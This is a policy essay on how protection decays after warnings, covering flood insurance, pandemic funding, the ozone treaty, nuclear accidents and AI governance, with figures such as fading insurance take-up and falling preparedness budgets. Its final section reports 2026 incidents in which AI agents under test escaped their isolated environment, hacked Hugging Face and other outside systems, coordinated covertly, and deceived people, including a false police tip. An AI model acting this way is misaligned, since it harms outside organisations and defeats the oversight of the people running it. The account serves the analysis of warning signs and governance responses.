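People can act on a warning and pay for protection, then lose it before the danger comes. Maintaining protection is the last step of the warning chain, and it often fails without anyone deciding to give up. For example, a household lets an insurance policy lapse, or a legislature leaves a budget unchanged while prices rise.

### Flood insurance after a flood

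American flood insurance gives a good measure of this decay, because homeowners choose each year whether to buy it and the government records every policy. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched insurance records from 2,704 counties with 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. He compared insurance take-up in each flooded community with its level the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide changes. The government set the price of insurance and, during those years, didn't raise it in response to floods.

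Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person showed no trend. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its starting level a year later. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. The 9% is a relative increase, so in a town where 20 households in 100 had insurance, about 22 would have it at the peak.

Suppose the increase fades evenly over nine years and floods come every thirty. The average gain during the nine years is 4.5%, and over the whole thirty it is

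4.5% × 9/30 = 1.35%.

If the floods come exactly thirty years apart, the gain is gone by the time the next one comes. If they come at random but average one every thirty years, only about one in four comes while any of the gain remains.

People also bought insurance after floods they only heard about in the news. In dry communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community. People at the far end of a market responded as much as those near the flood, though a market can stretch for hundreds of miles (the one around Minneapolis stretches for more than 400). They also responded just as much when the flooded county had a flood history unlike their own, so they don't seem to have considered what the flood implied for their own homes.

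### Forgetting and moving away

Gallagher tested whether homeowners could have been learning from the full record of floods, as a careful statistician would. In his model, someone who knows of S floods in t years estimates the chance of a flood next year as

(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where α and β describe what the person believed at the start. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession.

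If two towns have each had five floods in fifty years and only one of them floods the next year, then by Laplace's rule its residents should put the chance of a flood in the following year at 7/53, or 13.2%, compared with 6/53, or 11.3%, in the other town. After ten years without a flood in either town, the estimates fall to 11.1% and 9.5%. The estimate for the recently flooded town is still a sixth higher, so a resident who remembered everything would have no reason to return to the other town's level of insurance.

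The actual increase was too large at first and faded too fast to fit this model. Models that gave older floods less weight fit better. If evidence loses 20% of its weight each year, for example, a flood has only 13% of its original weight after nine years.

Turnover could produce a similar pattern without anyone forgetting, if newcomers don't know about floods that happened before they arrived. Gallagher found that this explanation could fit the data if about 5.5% of residents were new each year, which is the average for American counties. The evidence for it is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in growing communities and much less in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ reliably from those with few. Gallagher had only community totals, so he couldn't tell whether the people who dropped their policies had forgotten the flood or sold their houses.

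Some of the decay may simply reflect insurance requirements expiring. Homeowners who accept federal disaster aid must keep flood insurance, usually for three years. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, found that insurance purchases rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and that the effect died out within three years. Once she accounted for policies that the aid rules required, the voluntary increase was only 1.5%, so many homeowners may never have changed their minds about floods.

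### The exception after Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012. Many mortgages inside the official flood zone required flood insurance, but it was optional outside. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found that purchases jumped inside the zone and returned to their old level in three years. Within 250 metres outside the zone, they rose from about 26 policies per 100 houses to about 43, and were still near that level when the data ended in 2021.

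People inside and outside the flood zone probably learned different things from the storm. Almost everyone inside already knew they lived in a flood zone, whereas about 32% of the houses just outside it flooded, many perhaps for the first time. More than half of the extra policies inside the zone were cheap group policies tied to disaster aid, and after three years their owners had to pay much more to stay insured. Outside the zone, people could keep buying a policy for about $400 a year. Since the people who were surprised could also stay insured for less, the comparison can't show whether surprise or price mattered more.

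Even this durable protection depended on a pricing rule. The government began changing how it set premiums in late 2021, and the cheap policies are no longer widely available. EconoFact's *Fewer US Homes Are Insured Against Floods, Even as Risks Are Rising* (2024) reports that the reform lost the national programme 83,000 policies in 2023, on top of about 81,000 it would have lost anyway. The new prices sensibly match each home's risk more closely, but some people responded by dropping their insurance.

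### The issue-attention cycle

Public attention to a problem can also fade while the problem remains. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, some grow discouraged or bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. In the last stage, the old problem gets only occasional attention.

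In this account, people lose interest because they have learned something, not because they have forgotten. A reminder of the danger would help a homeowner who has forgotten a flood, but it might do little for a voter who remembers the problem and has decided that the solution costs too much.

In a passage reproduced in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), Downs wrote that institutions created while public interest is high "almost always persist" after it fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. It turned out to be a poor choice. The government replaced the office within three years of his writing and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of its programmes, such as Head Start, survived.

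Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In the five policy areas where they could compare the years before and after the busiest decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. The government was also more likely to replace an organization than to abolish it. These findings support Downs, but a count of reorganizations doesn't show whether an organization still has the money and staff to do its job.

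### Pandemic preparedness

After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress began funding two programmes that would matter in any epidemic. One gives grants to state and local health departments for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency staff, and the other prepares hospitals for emergencies. The table draws on Coalition for Health Funding's *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making* (2020), The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* and AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026).

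| Programme | Early high | 2020 | 2026 | President's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local preparedness grants | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | $735 million | $350 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | $515 million (2004) | $276 million | $240 million | None |

Consumer prices rose by about 80% between 2002 and 2026, and the state and local grants now buy less than half of what they did at first. Some of the early money may have covered one-time startup costs. But the hospital programme is smaller today than before COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

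Other protections had lapsed by 2020. The national stockpile had distributed most of its high-grade masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. A White House office for pandemics, set up after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, stopped being a separate office in 2018. Health departments had lost about 56,000 jobs in a decade, according to CHEAC's *TFAH Report Examines Chronic Underfunding of Public Health and Emergency Preparedness Systems*. Planners in Washington had designed ER One, an emergency department for attacks and epidemics. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Congress never provided the $120 million needed to finish it, and the hospital got ten new emergency rooms and a warehouse.

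These cuts alone don't explain the country's poor response to COVID-19. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States the best prepared country in the world, so either the index measured the wrong things or the government failed to use what it had. Some earlier investments did help. In 2006, amid fears of bird flu, Congress created an agency to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, and in 2020 that agency helped fund the COVID-19 vaccines.

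Emergency funding for public health rose sharply after the pandemic began. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) argues that health departments can't build a lasting workforce on short-term supplements, and that many states now face a sudden drop in funds as these expire. The group campaigns for more public health spending, but its argument is sound, since few skilled people will take a job that ends with the emergency.

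The 2027 request would widen the gap between supplies and staff. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* keeps funding for the national stockpile and the purchase of medical countermeasures. The hospital programme would end and its work would move to the state and local grants, which would lose more than half their money. Together the two programmes would fall from $975 million to $350 million, a cut of 64%. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11 era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that Texas, which received more than $20 million for its hospitals that year, thought it was unlikely to replace the money soon because its own budget was fixed until August 2027.

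Trust for America's Health (2025) calculated that the president's proposal for 2026 would have cut the CDC's budget by 53%, but Congress left the budget almost unchanged. Congress can't protect staff as easily. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* (2026) reports that the number of the CDC's most senior career officials has fallen by 43% since December 2024, and that the agency had gone nearly a year without a permanent director.

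The study of presidential elections found that voters reward relief but not preparedness. A politician who lets these programmes shrink therefore risks little until the next epidemic.

### What became of early commitments on AI

Governments made their first large commitments on AI in late 2023, after ChatGPT brought the subject to public attention. In October of that year, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first models thought to have passed the threshold, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out soon afterwards.

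Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so its repeal, unlike the decline in flood insurance, did not depend on the public forgetting anything. Because Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, Trump could cancel it without one. With his June 2026 order on early access to models, Trump was partly rebuilding, on a voluntary basis, something the government had earlier had the power to demand.

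Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its list of subjects, but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, with a mandate to set standards, run voluntary tests for national security risks and assess foreign systems. Both are replacements of the kind that Peters and Hogwood counted, but an outsider could not tell from the new names that the American centre has far less money than the British one and, in November 2026, had no permanent head.

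The focus of the AI summits changed as well. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and investment received much more attention there. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi a year later.

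The Seoul promises have partly survived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. But companies face no penalty for breaking the promises, and a company can rewrite its framework when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The safety report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, may be that summit's most durable product, because it comes out regularly whatever the next summit is about.

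### Decay and obsolescence

Protection against floods can stay useful for decades if people maintain it, but a safety test for AI can become useless even if it keeps its budget and staff, because AI systems advance beyond what it was designed to test.

Suppose officials build a test for programming tasks of up to 24 hours, eight times as long as those the best AI systems could reliably complete in May 2026. If the length of task that AI can reliably complete triples every year, after about 23 months the best systems will reliably complete even the test's longest tasks. Protection that faded as slowly as flood insurance would retain almost 80% of its strength by then.

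So a fixed test or threshold for AI is likely to become obsolete well before people lose interest in it. A well-staffed institute can build a new test, but if it loses its staff, the old one is never replaced. In a field that changes this quickly, a budget cut can disable an institute that would have survived the same cut in a slower field. Suppose an institute replaces its test every 18 months, and each test lasts 23 months. Its test is always current. If a budget cut doubles the replacement time to 36 months, the test will be out of date for 13 months in every 36, or more than a third of the time.

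Forgetting is probably a smaller danger for AI than for floods or pandemics, because new systems and new incidents keep the subject in the news. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found that a flood raised insurance purchases substantially more if another had occurred the year before. Frequent reminders may work the same way for AI, unless people get used to incidents that do little harm, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. The early commitments suggest that a change of government or in a company's interests is a greater threat than forgetting.

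### Making protection last

Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance that runs for several years or renews automatically, so that a homeowner who does nothing stays insured. If this kept the whole 9% increase until the next flood thirty years later, the average gain would be 9% instead of 1.35%. But automatic renewal can also keep people in policies that were a mistake to buy. Gallagher notes that most homeowners at the time paid 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and that some bought insurance because of a flood that was little evidence of their own risk.

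A legal duty can also keep people protected while it applies. Before Sandy, homeowners in New York's flood zone held about three times as many flood insurance policies per house as those just outside it, partly because mortgage rules required coverage and partly because their risk was higher. But someone has to enforce the duty, and Gallagher notes that the mortgage rule is not widely enforced nationally.

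Standing budgets are safer than yearly ones, but lawmakers can still cut or divert them. In 2010 Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund to provide money every year without a new vote. By 2020 the fund had half of what Congress first intended, because lawmakers had moved money to other purposes, and the 2027 budget request would abolish it. A reserve that keeps unspent money is better protected. The same request includes no new money for the CDC's rapid response fund for infectious diseases, but that fund can still spend what it has.

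If an AI law fixed every detail, its tests and thresholds would soon be wrong but would remain in force. Some recent laws make the duty permanent but the details easier to change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can change that threshold without a new act, unless the Parliament or the member states object. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order. From 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but any change still requires the legislature to act. The EU's process is quicker, but a Commission that wanted to please the industry could use it to raise the threshold until it covered few models.

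## What was different when warnings were acted on

Governments and companies have sometimes acted on a warning in time to prevent most of the harm, and these cases help show which obstacles matter. If an obstacle was just as common when people acted, it can't by itself explain why others failed to act.

### How governments came to protect the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

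The CFC industry resisted regulation for a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while lobbying Congress to delay regulation. Consumers acted first, and in 1975 the household-goods company Johnson Wax said it would give up CFC sprays. Other companies followed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols by 1978. The ban cost little because pump sprays did the same job.

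Progress then stopped. American regulators proposed in 1980 to limit other uses of CFCs, but the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Most European governments opposed limits. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that as chief American negotiator he came across an official European instruction typed on a French CFC manufacturer's letterhead.

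In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research but set no limits. At the last moment the United States and its allies added a resolution that, according to Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. Benedick adds that satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

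DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs in September 1986. Its own scientists had calculated that growing production would damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. The company also had commercial reasons, since CFCs were barely profitable and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, and an international limit would bind their European rivals too.

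The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Governments signed it before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, which most of them still considered an anomaly. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came in March 1988. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete ban, and within a decade production had fallen by more than 80%.

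This warning met many of the obstacles that stopped others. Instruments discarded the signal, companies protected their sales, and public attention faded. But the hazard developed slowly enough that people had several chances to act. If each attempt to turn a warning into action has a 26% chance of success, as in the earlier example of a six-step chain, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 78%.

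### Did the substitutes already exist?

People often say that the ozone treaty was easy because substitutes for CFCs were ready, which is partly true. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

But the known substitutes still had to be developed before they could be used in products such as refrigerators. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, explains in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that in 1979 DuPont expected substitutes to cost at least twice as much as CFCs and to need ten years of research. DuPont did no more work on them before giving the same assessment in 1986. Governments then agreed on the 50% cut, which led companies to make the crucial advances.

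Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. The number was flat before 1987, then rose by about 400% relative to patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by about 135% under a second method of comparison. The rise was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed.

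In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke replies to Parson that technology and politics helped each other advance. The patent record is compatible with this. Chemists knew which molecules to try, so governments could expect a moderate cut to be affordable, and the research that followed made a complete ban affordable too.

### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The same valve fault and operator mistake had occurred at an Ohio plant in 1977. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned that such an event could be serious at full power, but his warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

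The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission called for better training and emergency planning, and the federal regulator tightened its rules. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect plants and compare their performance. Companies accepted this partly because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Most were also regional monopolies, so they could share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor. AI companies also risk a public backlash if one of them has an accident, but they compete with each other, so sharing what they know about safety could help a rival.

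Other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did draft voluntary guidelines on how countries should notify and help one another after a nuclear accident.

Chernobyl was different because the fallout crossed borders. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notice of an accident and one on assistance. The IAEA could move quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and existing guidelines gave negotiators a text to start from.

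The two conventions dealt with what a country must do after an accident, so they did not make any reactor safer. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organizations did little until the second half of the 1990s. They then spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide checking and repairing their programs. In 1998, Congress limited companies' liability for honest statements about how ready they were, which made it safer to share information about faults.

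Little went wrong on the day. In one of the worse failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still dispute whether the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little had hardly more trouble than those that had done a lot. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already corrected. The prevention paradox makes the dispute hard to settle, but both sides can be partly right. If checking a system costs $1,000 and a failure would cost $5,000, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 20%. For a bank that would lose $1 million from a failure, the threshold is 0.1%.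 Repairing the banks' systems could therefore have been worthwhile even if checking every office computer was not.

Organizations acted here without a smaller disaster to prompt them. The fault was easy to demonstrate, the deadline was fixed, and an organization that did nothing would bear much of the loss itself. None of these three conditions holds for the most serious warnings about AI.

### Kingdon's three streams

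The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how subjects reach the top of the agenda in Washington. It describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who use the window to push a prepared proposal.

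Regulators had a proposal on CFCs in 1980, but it lacked political support and the problem seemed to be shrinking. By 1986 the Antarctic ozone hole had revived concern, and DuPont's change of position had weakened the opposition. The resolution passed at Vienna had already set negotiators a deadline.

The model is hard to refute, because anyone looking back at a new law can find a problem, a proposal and some political support. It is more useful as advice. If windows are short, governments will probably adopt whatever someone has already drafted, even if it addresses only part of the problem. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty on notification, a subject on which the IAEA already had a draft.

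### Five proposed conditions

AI governance researchers have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and proposed five conditions under which a warning shot leads to an international agreement. An institution must already exist, the cause must be clear, the harm must cross borders, governments' interests must align, and a solution must be available. The table applies these conditions to the four cases and to the year 2000 problem.

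| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, domestic | Domestic reform |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for notification | Two conventions in five months |
| Ozone | Yes | Only after signing | Expected | Partly | Partly | Binding cuts |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | An agreement in 2025, without the United States or means of enforcement |
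| Year 2000 | Partly | Yes | Expected | Yes | Yes | Repairs, no treaty |

Only Chernobyl clearly meets all five. The proposal treats CFC substitutes as ready before the treaty, but the patent evidence contradicts this. Hindsight bias may explain the mistake.

Four cases are also too few to support five conditions. Two of them, Chernobyl and ozone, each led to a binding treaty within about two years. A yes-or-no trait unrelated to treaties would match that pattern exactly one time in 16, so a researcher who checked 20 such traits would have a 72% chance of finding at least one match. The researchers had plausible reasons for their five conditions, so they weren't choosing at random, but they already knew the outcomes when they chose.

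Explaining a treaty by political alignment also comes close to saying that governments agree when they want to agree. Alignment can help predict a treaty only if someone measures it before the negotiations.

Governments have also reached agreements without a warning shot. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before any disaster in either place. This suggests that the conditions make agreement easier but are not required for it.

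Two other lists overlap with this one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, studied the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread worldwide in 2017. They emphasize how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, which channels for coordination exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes eight criteria, including that the event be sudden and that it turn people against further AI development. It requires only that people believe AI caused the event. The ozone case fits this requirement better than it would fit a requirement for proof, since Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

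All three lists include preparation before the event, which is also the best-supported condition. In the Chernobyl case, we can trace how preparation worked, from the guidelines to the conventions.

### Which conditions AI meets in late 2026

AI has the beginnings of an institution. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no international body has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

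The channel may have little information to share because, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, American and Chinese companies do not currently supply what it would need. No federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government, and China divides oversight among several agencies.

Some harms are easier to trace to their cause than others. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. After a pandemic, investigators would have to establish where the pathogen came from and then whether AI had helped someone make it. They still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. AI's role in a cyberattack can also be unclear. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* mentions a July 2026 attack on water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody has confirmed what part AI played in it.

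AI can easily do harm across borders, because people can use a model far from its developer, and an agent can attack computers in other countries. But no AI incident has yet harmed many countries at once the way Chernobyl's fallout did.

Political alignment is weakest on limits on AI development. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The United States had just tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

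The two countries are closer to agreement on narrower matters. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a promise to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing how to define it. In 1986, rivals who disagreed about much else agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. A treaty on reporting AI incidents is therefore more plausible than one that limits what companies may build.

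### What governments could adopt

A solution is the hardest condition to meet, because the measures closest to adoption deal with only part of the danger.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report incidents, at home and between governments | A fault that one developer hides and others repeat | The first incident, and any that the developer doesn't notice |
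| Outside testing before release | The release of a model with a danger that testers know how to look for | Harm during training or internal use, and models that behave differently when tested |
| Shutdown plans agreed with cloud companies | Further harm from a system that people have found and can reach | Hidden copies, and models whose weights are public |
| A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Some acceleration, and dangers that researchers find in time | Dangers that take longer to find |
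| A verified limit on computing power for training | Much larger training runs in the countries that take part | Better methods that need less computing power, and countries that stay out |

Reporting is the closest to being in place, since California and the European Union already require some of it. Testing and shutdown plans need little new technology, but someone must have the authority to use them. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks now, so that negotiators have a text ready when a crisis comes. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in an emergency.

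A verified limit would reduce the largest danger most directly, but it is the furthest from adoption. The same researchers think that China can't accept outside access to its models and training, and that the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty. Inspection has precedents, however. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including some that countries broke.

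None of these measures is a substitute like HFC-134a, which let companies give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators. Weaker or more specialized AI systems could do some of the work companies want from more capable ones, but nobody knows how to build a system far more capable than people and keep it reliably under control.

Dugoua's result offers some hope, because it suggests that a binding limit can lead companies to invent what they need to meet it. A law that let developers train more capable models only after proving that they could control them would give developers a strong reason to learn how. But chemists had good candidates to start from and could measure whether a new gas cooled a refrigerator. AI researchers have no comparable test of control, so a company might satisfy the law with a method that only seemed to work.

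Governments could also start with modest rules, as the treaty did, and tighten them as they learn more. The treaty took three years to go from a 50% cut in CFCs to a complete ban. Over the same period, the length of task that AI can reliably complete would grow 27-fold if it kept tripling every year.

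## What followed when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By October, OpenAI and its rivals had disclosed that their agents had entered or attacked other outside systems too. Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in but did not stop it. The break-in was also a possible warning to everyone else, and the following months show how far companies and governments were willing to act on it.

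### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were looking for material that might help them pass the test.

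Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026) reports that a model had invented an online identity and tried to get people to approve malicious code. In October, Anthropic added that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the site's spam filter caught it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

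Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists more cases. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website holding health information and scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times.

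### The signs OpenAI saw beforehand

In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks that they could not complete without internet access, which it had blocked. One agent left a note on a shared system in case another could help: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the system became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had got onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen both the message board and the forbidden access.

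On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test but decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the shared system. OpenAI shut that system down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

People noticed the danger but did not pass the warning on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The 27 June alert did reach people who could act, but they may have found it hard to take seriously because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Shuttle engineers had similarly grown used to damaged O-rings.

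OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Such signals are easier to find in hindsight, and OpenAI's investigators went back through millions of records. That is a good defence for overlooking one odd note in May, but a poor one for restarting the tests on 7 July, when staff already knew that agents had seized a shared system. Suppose pausing the tests for another two weeks would have cost $1 million, and a break-in would cost OpenAI $50 million in lost work and legal trouble. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points.

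OpenAI was also slow to see that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had already gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. It realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, only because they had also attacked its internal systems and set off an alert. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway.

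### How long the victims waited to hear

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later. Other victims waited much longer. One of Anthropic's models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. The department had processed none of the applications. The Australian government also learned only after a delay that agents had targeted its health site.

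A victim that doesn't know about an attack can't repair the weakness or check what the attacker took. Governments also can't judge how common a problem is from only the cases companies choose to disclose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Many of these cases came to light only because OpenAI began a broad review of its records after July.

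A reporting deadline would shorten only part of this delay. If a company takes 120 days to discover an incident and 15 days to report it, a one-day deadline would cut the wait from 135 days to 121. Because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident, they may also give it a reason not to look for one. Requiring companies to search their own records for incidents would help victims more.

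### What was voluntary and what was binding

The table lists the main responses. It draws on the sources already named and on Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026), and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

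| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 July | OpenAI stopped the hacking test and shut down the research model and its relatives | Voluntary | OpenAI decides case by case what may restart |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause in part of its training | Voluntary | Over by 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another escape | Voluntary | Over on 1 October |
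| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on safety | Voluntary | No legal penalty for breaking it |
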